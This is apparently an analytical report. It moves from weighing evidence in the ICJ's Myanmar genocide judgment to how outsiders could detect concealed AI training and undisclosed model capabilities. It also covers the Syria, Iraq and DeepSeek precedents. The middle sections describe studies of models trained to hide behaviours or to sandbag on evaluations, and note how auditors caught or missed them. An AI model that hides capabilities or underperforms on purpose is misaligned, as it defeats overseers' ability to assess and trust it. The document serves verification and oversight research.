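It is less convincing against the factors to which the majority gave most weight. A judge might start with even odds between an intent to destroy and an intent only to expel. She might think that attacks on fleeing people and violence against children are each three times as likely if the intent was to destroy, and that sexual violence is twice as likely. If the three are independent, her odds of an intent to destroy rise to 18 to 1, or about 95 per cent. But most of the Rohingya survived, and if that is three times as likely under an intent only to expel, her odds fall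 to 6 to 1, or about 86 per cent. This would be a strong case for an ordinary civil claim, but it is hardly "fully conclusive".

These figures are made up, but they show where the two sides could disagree. The survival of so many Rohingya is strong evidence against an intent to destroy if "destroy" requires deaths. It is weaker evidence if a group can also be destroyed through grave mental harm or the break-up of its families, as the majority's broader reading allows. A judge who accepts that reading will give less weight to the number who escaped, so she may reach 95 per cent where a more traditional colleague reaches 86.

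The judges could also have differed over how to treat the missing orders. It remains possible that the army intended only to expel the Rohingya, because nobody outside it knows what its commanders told their troops. If Myanmar is responsible for that ignorance, it seems unfair to let it benefit from the doubt. But intent is the decisive question, and resolving the doubt against Myanmar comes close to making it prove its innocence, which *Corfu Channel* does not permit.

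The dissenters' two alternatives are also stronger when combined. An expulsion in which vengeful soldiers exceeded their orders would fit more of the evidence than either expulsion or revenge alone, but it would still not explain well why the worst acts recurred in different townships.

The majority was probably right that the army meant to destroy a substantial part of the Rohingya. It was more convincing than the dissenters on counter-insurgency, and it filled the biggest gap in the mission's reasoning by relying on the treatment of children and of people in flight. The dissenters have a serious case that the evidence left room for another reasonable explanation, and this question is much closer. An extremely brutal expulsion, which commanders tolerated because it worked, is less likely than a genocidal campaign but not absurd. The majority's answer is most persuasive to someone who already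 accepts its wider understanding of what destroying a group means.

The 9 to 6 vote on whether only one inference is reasonable is also awkward, because six experienced judges read the same evidence and thought other explanations were reasonable too. The split is no legal obstacle, since each judge applies the test for herself and the Court decides by majority. But it should make an outside reader somewhat less confident in the conclusion than the words "fully convinced" suggest.

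### When a state must investigate

Akin reports that a state's duty to investigate arises when there are "reasonable grounds to suspect" one of the acts in Article III of the Convention, which covers genocide, conspiracy, incitement, attempt and complicity. The Court therefore applied a lower standard to this duty than to proof of genocide.

| Question | What the Court required |
|---|---|
| Did Myanmar commit genocide? | Fully conclusive evidence |
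| Did it fail to prevent or punish genocide? | A high level of certainty, appropriate to the seriousness of the claim |
| Did it have to investigate? | Reasonable grounds to suspect a prohibited act |

The mission's 2018 call for an investigation of senior officers fits the last row well. A body that cannot prove genocide can still gather enough evidence to oblige a government to investigate. Under the Court's rule, a government that receives a credible report of this kind must act without waiting for a final judgment.

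The investigation must be prompt, thorough, effective, independent and impartial. Myanmar had set up several commissions, held some military proceedings and prosecuted a few soldiers, but the Court found that these steps together were not enough. The state has to make a real attempt to find out whether there is a case against someone, though it does not have to convict people when there is none.

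The votes show that a judge could find a breach of the duty to punish without finding that genocide was proved. Six judges did not think genocide was proved, but only four disagreed that Myanmar had failed to punish, so at least two of the six must have voted against Myanmar here. The most likely reason is that they thought the suspicion of genocide was strong enough to require a proper investigation, even though the evidence did not convince them that genocide had happened.

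### Myanmar's response

According to The Straits Times, the government's spokeswoman, Khaing Khaing Soe, complained that the judges had not been unanimous and said that Myanmar had been "unjustly accused" and had made "every effort" to answer the Court's questions. She also said officials would need time to study more than 300 pages of decision and opinions. The foreign ministry called the result a "great disappointment" (AFP).

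The government's complaint about the vote has no legal force, because a majority is enough and the judgment is final. Its criticism would have been stronger if it had used the dissenters' argument. But then it would have had to defend the operations as an expulsion or a collective punishment, while it still maintains in public that its soldiers were fighting insurgents. Its lawyers could argue these alternatives in court more easily than a spokeswoman could at a press conference.

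China supported Myanmar's position, expressing concern about "jurisdiction overreach and expanded interpretation". The United States said it was studying the decision. ARSA, whose attacks came just before the clearance operations, welcomed the judgment as an "important step towards justice", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Myanmar dismisses the U.N. court's ruling on its responsibility for Rohingya genocide* (2026).

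The Court ordered Myanmar to investigate suspects, let the Rohingya return safely and compensate them for losses it cannot otherwise repair. Myanmar must report within two years on what it has restored and how much compensation it proposes. It has said it will take refugees back "as and when situations permit", but this commits it to very little because the country is in a civil war.

The Court's order to investigate may be the hardest to carry out, because the investigation would have to be independent of Min Aung Hlaing. He commanded the army in 2017, was named first on the mission's list of people to investigate, seized power in 2021 and became president in 2026.

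## What outsiders can observe of concealed AI training and undisclosed capabilities

Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements to limit or halt AI training because they fear that more capable systems could cause a catastrophe. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight papers from 2024 and 2025 that propose such agreements or ways to enforce them. Four of the papers propose banning training that uses more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. The lowest limit is 10²⁴, and the highest, in two of the papers, is 10²⁷.

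A state that kept to a limit on AI development while a rival secretly ignored it could fall behind. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that states may therefore refuse to accept limits unless they can check on each other. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project that outsiders may not know exists, an established AI company, and academics or other researchers with few resources.

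A violator could hide a training run or a finished model's capabilities. Training physically requires chips, electricity, buildings and staff. A capability is a property of the model, which is a large file of numbers, and it may show only when someone gives the model the right test. The developer may know about an undisclosed capability and keep quiet, or may never have tested for it. A company can also train a model openly and still not report everything it can do.

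A capability can be evidence of hidden work. Scher's 28 suggestions for checking compliance include testing models for improvements that the developer's declarations can't explain. But such an improvement might come from a better training method, which would be legal if the agreement limited only the number of operations.

### The size of a training run

If a training run of 10²⁶ operations lasts 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, each chip completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. That rate is about 40 per cent of the maximum for an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

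*10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000 chips*

If each chip needs 1.4 kW, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the site needs about 45 MW. Other reasonable assumptions give a similar answer. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 kW for each chip. A whole facility typically has about 1.3 times the power capacity of its computing equipment, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, a public database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. Together these give 42 MW.

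The same calculation shows how much the choice of limit matters.

| Limit on training (operations) | Papers that would ban training above it | Chips for a 90-day run at the limit | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 320 | 0.45 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 1 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 10²⁶ | None | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 2 | 320,000 | 450 MW |

The ninety-day training time is also an assumption. A developer willing to wait a year could do the 10²⁶ run with a quarter of the chips, at a site of about 11 MW. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability, so an agreement would have to keep lowering its limit to have the same effect.

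The research behind those better methods is much harder to see than the training. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. He considers clusters of that size "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

### Satellite images and electricity records

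Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is visible from above. Epoch AI measures the chillers and cooling towers in satellite and aerial images to estimate how much power a site can use. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI then also uses building permits and company disclosures to estimate the site's computing capacity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes that step harder for others to repeat.

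Koopmanschap and Barten think that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW if nobody tries to hide them. A data centre of that size is a fairly small building with tall cooling towers beside it, which is an unusual combination. A 1 MW data centre has the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a 0.1 MW one fits into a 12-metre container. The 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis, in which a computer program found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

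At 45 MW, the example run is well above the threshold, but that threshold applies only if the owner isn't hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s or their equivalent, a range that includes the example's 32,000 chips. So satellites would probably find the site if the developer had built it in the ordinary way, but a failed search would not prove that there was no run.

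The harder problem is that satellite images show a site's capacity but not how it is used. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 170 MW of power for its computing equipment and the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s. If its chips ran as efficiently as those in the example, the site could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days, or it could be used to run models for customers during that time. Epoch AI notes that developers may use the data centres it tracks to experiment with models, train them or deploy them.

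Infrared images can add evidence that a site is in use by showing that it gives off heat. They cannot show that anyone is training a model, because chips give off heat whatever they are computing. The mission's satellite images had a similar limit, since they showed burned villages but not who had burned them. Those images were still evidence of violence, whereas a working data centre is evidence only that its owner could have broken the agreement.

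Electricity records are better evidence of how much computing a site has done. A load of 45 MW for 90 days adds up to about 97 GWh, and it would stay nearly constant day and night, whereas an office building's load would not. But smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also use power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, the largest of which can draw up to 500 MW. An investigator would also need the electricity company to hand over its records, which is unlikely if the state is behind the project.

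These records may be more useful for ruling out a violation than for proving one. A site that used only a tenth of the 97 GWh can't have completed the example run on chips like these, but a site that used all of it might have completed the run or might have been serving customers. Detailed measurements of how the load varies can help distinguish training from deployment, but Baker and colleagues consider them too coarse to settle any of the questions an inspector would have to answer without other evidence.

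A violator may not need a hidden building. Baker and colleagues distinguish between running an undeclared data centre and using a declared one for undeclared purposes. In the second case, inspectors know where the chips are, but the developer lies about how it uses them. Satellite images are almost useless for detecting this, so inspectors would need equipment inside the data centre or attached to its connections.

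*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that an inspector make a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, of all the data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator could later have to show that the work it declared matches those hashes. This is a promising way to catch false declarations, but it would not help find undeclared data centres, a problem the paper explicitly leaves aside.

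### Counting chips

Investigators can also trace chips from the factories to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

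A million chips would be enough for about 30 runs of the size in the example at once, but that does not mean anyone is carrying them out. The missing chips may be spread among thousands of owners with a few hundred each. They would matter for concealed training if one party had gathered tens of thousands of them.

Tracing a chip to its owner also doesn't show where it is. Epoch has identified the facilities that house only about 15 per cent of the 20.2 million, although it looked just for large sites. A company could own its chips openly and still keep some in a building that no inspector has visited.

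New chips would be easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, only three firms make the fast memory they need, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced machines for printing circuits. An agreement could require these companies to record every chip they produce. Such a register would help much less with the millions of chips already sold, so a state planning to cheat would do best to set some aside before signing.

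### Employees and intelligence agencies

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself. One uses security features built into the chips, and two use separate devices, either to intercept data passing between chips or to measure things like the chips' power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, because a determined violator could get around them.

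They think that the three methods involving people are closest to ready for use, because the technical ones still need a lot of development. An employee may also know things that an image can't show, such as what the chips were training, who ordered it and whether her managers told her to keep it from inspectors. The mission never had witnesses like this from inside the army.

Training a leading model has usually involved hundreds of people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding those at Microsoft, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. If each of 287 people had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 94 per cent. With 30 people, it would be about 26 per cent.

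These numbers are probably too optimistic for a secret state project. Its managers would choose loyal staff, watch them closely and tell most of them very little, so 1 per cent may be far too high. The project could also need fewer people, since AI systems are taking over more of AI development. Builders and electricians would still know that a data centre existed, but not necessarily what it was for.

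An agreement could give employees better reasons to come forward. Scher suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Large rewards may also attract false reports, so inspectors would want to confirm what a witness said, for example by searching the building she had described.

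The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent for that kind of inspection. Its inspectors can visit any site in a member state at short notice, and the state has no right to refuse. The rule might deter violations, but no government has ever requested such a visit, so it remains untested against a state determined to keep inspectors out.

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit informants and look for unusual purchases, chip rentals or hiring without the suspect's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work, according to Baker and colleagues. Scher thinks secret AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes because only the chips and data centres leave much physical trace. Other countries may also have to trust an agency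 that won't reveal its sources and has its own reasons to accuse a rival.

### Looking for something hidden in a model

None of these methods shows what a finished model can do. Finding that out requires testing the model. In recent experiments, researchers have hidden something in a model to see whether others could find it.

The largest of these, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), is about hidden behaviours rather than capabilities, but the tester's problem is similar. The researchers trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country, and not to admit it. Another AI system then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The investigation counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

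The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts when it could only chat with the models. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by having a helper model write many different texts for the suspect model to continue, outside the usual conversation format. Success depended heavily on what the researchers had hidden and how they had trained the model. Through chat alone, the investigator found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64.

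In this experiment, no tool that read or altered a model's internal calculations did as well as the best tools that worked only with text, though such tools helped a little with some of the easier models. One of them, meant to push the model towards honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent. Outsiders may still need more than a public chat window, because the most successful tool requires a more direct way of entering text than ordinary chat products usually offer.

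A success rate of 58 per cent is encouraging because the investigator was a small, cheap model and a stronger one might do better. But it had ten guesses and worked from the premise that there was something to find. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment cannot show how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none. Without that false-positive rate, nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio of a positive report.

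### Models that underperform in tests

A capability is especially hard to find if the model does worse in tests than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether experts could detect this. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed, and a second team had to work out which ones.

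| Stage | Time | Models classified correctly | Underperforming models caught | Honest models wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without training the models | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| With permission to train them | 80 more person-hours | 2 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

In the first stage, the second team was confident that only one of the five models was fit to release, and that model was one of the two underperformers. In the second stage, the team correctly accused this model but dropped its accusation against the other underperformer. In both stages it accused a larger share of the honest models than of the dishonest ones. Taken literally, these results give an accusation a likelihood ratio below 1, which would make it slight evidence of honesty. Five models are far too few for that conclusion, and Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate a general detection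 rate. The first team had also set out to make the task difficult, and simpler methods mostly worked in an easier practice round.

The most useful result was that training on just one correct example of a task restored both underperforming models to their full ability on it. The second team would probably have caught the other underperformer too if it had had time to try this on the right task. But the same training sometimes improved honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. A tester who is allowed to train a model may therefore be able to show what it can do, but not that anyone concealed it.

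*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) examines a less demanding test, which psychologists use on people who may be faking a memory problem. Someone guessing on a hundred questions with four options each will get about 25 right. Someone who gets only 10 right probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them, because a guesser would score that low only about once in 7,000 attempts. The small models in the study did not show this pattern when told to underperform, and tended instead to favour answers in a particular position. A score far below chance would still be strong evidence of hidden knowledge, but a score near chance does not show that the knowledge is missing.

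### Results from an unreleased model

In all these experiments the testers had access to the model. Outsiders usually have to wait until the developer releases a model, and by then the developer may have been using it for some time.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about distances between points, part of a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published that summer, explained that the result came from an evaluation of an unreleased model, and reported ten more results on long-standing problems. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the company's statement that the ten results came from "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". OpenAI released that model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September, according to Axios' *AI is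 changing math* (2026). The model could therefore produce such results at least a month before its release.

This case shows how much outsiders depend on the developer, even though OpenAI announced the results itself rather than hiding the capability. Mathematicians could check the published proofs, which established that the model could produce at least those, but they could not give it problems of their own or find out what else it could do. Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success, so nobody outside the company could work out how often the model succeeded.

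If OpenAI had published nothing, outsiders would have had very little to notice. It claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem, at the prices it charged for an earlier model. No satellite image or electricity bill would reveal computing on that scale. Training the model must have used a great deal of power, but it would have used just as much if the model could not have solved any of the ten problems.

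## Whether the mission's reasoning works for findings about AI

Outsiders can learn as little about a model's abilities from its electricity use as the mission could learn about the army's purpose from hate speech or burned villages. The mission still reached a conclusion by combining several kinds of evidence and comparing explanations. Anyone who wanted to find concealed training or an undisclosed capability in the same way would have to accept something like this argument:

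1. What outsiders can observe is much more likely if the hidden fact is real than if it isn't.
2. Investigators can list the other explanations and exclude them.
3. Their sources are independent of each other.
4. A refusal to let investigators in is itself evidence.
5. The standard of proof suits the consequences of the finding.

If all five premises hold, an outside body can make a finding on reasonable grounds and others can act on it. The mission never set out its reasoning this way, and the comparison with AI is this report's own analysis. Published work on verifying AI agreements is more often about equipment. For example, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya sketches a system that rival states could fit to existing data centres.

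### What the evidence can distinguish

In Myanmar, the first premise held for only part of the evidence. If the army only wanted people gone, it is surprising that it killed those who were already fleeing, but it is not surprising that there were discriminatory laws.

AI investigators have an easier question to answer than the mission did, because a training run is a physical event. They need to establish whether the chips performed the operations, not why. The developer's state of mind matters only if investigators want to show that it hid the run on purpose, and an agreement could avoid even that by treating every undeclared run above the limit as a violation. That rule is harder to extend to undeclared capabilities, since a company that never ran the right test has done something quite different from one that concealed the result.

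The evidence of concealed AI development is weaker, though. The attack on Min Gyi left ruins, wounds and survivors, while a training run injures nobody and looks from outside like ordinary commercial computing. The nearest equivalent, as evidence, to the killings at the border would be testimony from an employee who saw the run, an internal log, or signs that a published model was trained on chips the developer claimed not to have.

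Investigators also have few past cases on which to base a starting probability. Historians can count expulsions and genocides, but no international agreement yet limits AI training, so nobody knows how often developers would break one. One reasonable investigator might start with a 1 per cent probability of a violation and another with 30 per cent. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise the first estimate to 17 per cent and the second to 90 per cent.

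### Excluding the other explanations

The mission wrote only three sentences on expulsion as an alternative explanation, and six of the Court's judges were still not convinced that anyone had ruled it out. For a suspicious data centre, the alternatives to rule out would include serving customers, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and a series of small training runs that the agreement allows.

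Investigators can check these explanations much more easily than an army's purpose if the owner cooperates. A company that spent three months serving customers has invoices, network traffic and users who can confirm it. Without cooperation, investigators can't use a satellite photograph to rule out any of these explanations.

Proof that a data centre has an innocent use would not rule out forbidden training there either. The Court accepted that an army can have two aims at once, and a data centre can likewise serve customers with half its chips while it trains a forbidden model with the other half.

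Outsiders also can't judge whether a better training method explains a sudden improvement in a company's models while developers keep their methods secret. The mission could draw its list of possible purposes from a long history of wars, whereas investigators of AI would have to allow for an explanation known only to the company they suspect.

### Whether the sources are independent

Suppose an investigator starts with a 5 per cent probability that a developer is hiding a training run. The figures are invented.

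| Evidence | Odds of a violation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One item with a likelihood ratio of 20 | 20 to 19 | 51% |
| Two independent items, each with a ratio of 5 | 25 to 19 | 57% |
| Two items with a ratio of 5 that repeat one source | 5 to 19 | 21% |

A ratio of 20 is strong evidence, but it only brings her to about even odds because her starting odds were so low. She may be unable to tell the cases in the last two rows apart. If a newspaper and a foreign government both report the run, she may conclude that it probably happened. But if the newspaper got the story from that government, the probability is only about one in five.

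The mission was fairly well protected against this error because it had hundreds of witnesses from villages far apart. An AI investigation's sources might be one defector, one intelligence agency and a competitor of the accused. Satellite images and electricity records would not depend on these sources, but they are also the easiest evidence to explain innocently.

### What a refusal shows

Myanmar's refusal to admit the mission was only weak evidence of genocide, and under *Corfu Channel* a refusal is not proof. AI developers have a better excuse for refusing than Myanmar did, because their methods are valuable and an inspector who reads the training code could pass it to a rival. If 95 per cent of violators and 90 per cent of honest developers would refuse a full inspection, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. It would raise a 5 per cent probability that a developer is in violation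 to about 5.3 per cent.

Refusing an inspection would be stronger evidence of a violation if the inspection revealed less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists several ways to limit what an inspector sees or has to trust, including tamper-proof enclosures for chips and taps on network cables. If only 30 per cent of honest developers refused such an inspection, against 90 per cent of violators, the ratio would be 3 and the probability of a violation would rise to about 14 per cent. That is still low, but the increase is a reason to develop these methods even if some violators would never agree to them.

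### Dair Alzour

Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in the Syrian desert, in September 2007. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2010), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), recounts that the agency's head told its board in June 2008 about an allegation that the building had been an unfinished nuclear reactor, constructed with North Korean help. Syria let inspectors visit that month, but by then it had cleared away the ruins and put up another building.

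The inspectors found particles of chemically processed natural uranium. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*, Syria claimed that the uranium came from the Israeli munitions. A laboratory could test this rival explanation, and in 2009 the agency judged it improbable because the particles had the wrong composition and shape. Other evidence came from satellite images, purchases and the infrastructure around the site. According to Dahl's *Ex-IAEA Official Adds Weight to Syria Atom Suspicion*, this evidence persuaded Olli Heinonen, the agency's former deputy head. The building also resembled the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon.

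The IAEA assessed the building in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), a report dated 24 May. In June its board (2011) noted the agency's conclusion that, despite the loss of information, the building was "very likely a nuclear reactor" and that Syria should have declared it. The board referred Syria to the UN Security Council, which took no action.

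Confirmation took another 15 years and a change of government. After Bashar al-Assad fell, Syria's new authorities let inspectors visit Dair Alzour and a second site in August 2026. The agency found infrastructure "consistent with a nuclear reactor" and about 73 tons of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*). The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, described the reactor as nearly complete and able to produce material for nuclear weapons (Al-Monitor, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*, 2026). He also did not rule out that Assad's government had set off explosions at the site to obstruct an investigation (Newsbeast, *Ο μη δηλωμένος αντιδραστήρας από την εποχή του Μπασάρ αλ Άσαντ*, 2026, a Greek account of his press conference).

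The 2011 finding therefore turned out to be right, and most of the premises held. Processed uranium is very hard to explain in a building with no nuclear purpose. The agency collected the particles itself, so this evidence did not depend on the governments that had made the allegation. The agency criticised Syria for not cooperating but did not treat that as proof. Yukiya Amano, then its director general, said that "we had obtained enough information to draw a conclusion".

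This is the most encouraging precedent for AI, but the two cases differ greatly in the evidence left behind. Uranium particles can stay in the soil for years after someone demolishes a reactor, while a data centre leaves no similar trace once its owner removes the chips. An AI inspector who arrived nine months late might find an empty hall and hear a plausible story about customers.

### Iraq

Iraq had given good reason for suspicion by 2002. It had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had denied having a biological weapons programme until 1995. UN inspectors left in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years. In October 2002 a US National Intelligence Estimate, the agreed view of the American intelligence agencies, concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence office disagreed about the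 nuclear programme.

The evidence seemed varied. Iraq had bought thousands of aluminium tubes that could have been parts for uranium centrifuges. Satellites photographed tanker trucks at suspected chemical sites, and a defector code-named Curveball described mobile laboratories for biological weapons. Iraq could not account for weapons it claimed to have destroyed in 1991, and its officials obstructed inspectors and tried to control interviews with scientists.

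After the invasion in March 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. Saddam Hussein had largely been hiding his own weakness, and had kept up some ambiguity about the weapons partly to deter Iran.

A US presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb examined the failure in 2005. It found that nearly all the information about mobile laboratories came from Curveball, who had made it up. American analysts had read about a hundred reports based on his account, which could easily look like a hundred separate pieces of evidence. The commission also found that the apparent increase in activity at the chemical sites might have come from photographing them more often. The same thing could easily happen with AI, since an agency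 that suspects a data centre will photograph it more often and see more deliveries.

The worst mistake was explaining away contrary evidence. When inspectors found no weapons, some analysts took this as a sign of how well Iraq had hidden them. But if finding weapons would have raised the probability that Iraq had them, finding none had to lower it.

Hans Blix, who led the UN's chemical and biological inspectors, reasoned more carefully. In February 2003 he told the Security Council that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for, but that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist". On 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion, he estimated that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, and the IAEA reported that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme.

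Iraq is the best argument against treating secrecy as evidence of guilt, but it does less to discredit inspections, because the inspectors were producing better information than the governments that wanted to act without them.

### DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, became famous in January 2025 when it released R1, a cheap model that rivalled some of the best American ones. US export rules barred it from buying the most powerful American chips, so people soon asked whether it had obtained them anyway. The case shows how outsiders reason about hidden training, although no treaty is involved and DeepSeek has no general duty to disclose its chips.

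The early claims were hard to check. In June 2025 US officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to CTV News, while Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, a weaker version. That September DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it also owned A100 chips, which it had used to prepare its experiments. The earlier omission did not prove a violation, because DeepSeek could have bought the A100s before the United States banned their sale to China in October 2022.

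In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell line. According to PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025), shell data centres in Southeast Asia had allegedly received 2,000 to 2,300 chips, which were then dismantled and shipped to China. Nvidia called this "far-fetched", and DeepSeek claimed to be training its next model on H800s and Huawei chips. The story relied on six unnamed people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*, and readers could not tell whether the six had learned of it separately.

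Two months later a senior US official, also unnamed, said that DeepSeek had trained its coming model on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia. The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reports that the official would not explain how the government knew, but predicted that DeepSeek would remove any technical signs of the chips. That prediction has the same flaw as the reasoning about Iraq, since a model without such signs would have seemed to confirm the accusation. Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reports that Chris McGuire, a former White House official, nevertheless responded that Chinese companies were "brazenly violating" the rules.

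Much better evidence appeared on 12 November 2026 in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a report by Unemployment Labs, a small American research group. When a developer starts to train a model, software fills it with random numbers, and their arrangement depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Some traces of this arrangement survive training, and the report describes a search for them in published models. Two versions of DeepSeek's V4, released in April, matched Blackwell chips, as did four models from three other Chinese companies.

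The matches are far too strong to be luck. The researchers tried about 6 trillion combinations and expected the best chance match to reach about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation. The weakest test they reported reached 20 sigma, and the strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385. Their method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their chips. However, 24 successes are consistent with an error rate of up to about 12 per cent, so this check is less persuasive than the statistical strength of the matches.

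The researchers could think of only one other explanation for the fingerprint, a specially configured chip from AMD, Nvidia's competitor. They excluded it for the smaller V4 model and considered it very unlikely for the others. Their leader, Will DePue, used to work for OpenAI, a competitor of DeepSeek. That connection matters less than it would for an unnamed source, because anyone with the skill can repeat the analysis on the published models.

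How much the fingerprint proves depends on the claim.

| Claim | Support from the fingerprint |
|---|---|
| A Blackwell chip generated V4's starting values | Very strong |
| DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwells | Good, though it could have switched chips after the start |
| The chips were in China | None |
| Someone broke the export rules | Little |

Chinese companies can use chips in other countries over the internet. *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* (Mahadik, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia, to which Nvidia may export Blackwells. The fingerprint fits rented chips in Malaysia and smuggled chips in Inner Mongolia equally well, so its likelihood ratio between the two explanations is about 1. The fingerprint also cannot settle the 2025 dispute about H100s, because H100s and H800s leave the same trace.

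DeepSeek's accusers were probably right about the type of chip, and DeepSeek's denial was probably false or incomplete if it referred to V4. The smuggling allegation remains unproved. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* calls it "an open secret" that Blackwells reach China "physically or virtually", but many people may believe this because they heard the same rumour.

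The researchers did not need satellites, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to detect concealed training. They estimate that the larger V4 model needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips. If each chip uses about 2 kW, including its share of the building's power, the total is at most 5 MW, half the size at which satellites reliably find even an unconcealed data centre. But the method works only because DeepSeek publishes its models. If a state kept its model secret, investigators would have nothing to examine, and now that developers know about the fingerprint, they can erase it.

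### DeepSeek's use of other companies' models

The other accusation is that DeepSeek trained its models on answers from American ones, a technique called distillation. Companies commonly distill their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors from distilling theirs.

OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating soon after R1 appeared, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*. In February 2026 OpenAI told US lawmakers that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had disguised their origin to get around its restrictions. It also claimed that employees had written code to collect answers for distillation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI claims China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling U.S. models* (2026).

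Eleven days later Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with its model Claude to DeepSeek. The company had noticed accounts with shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and it traced them to particular researchers through data attached to their requests. This evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders cannot examine the logs. DeepSeek's share was also only about 1 per cent of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies.

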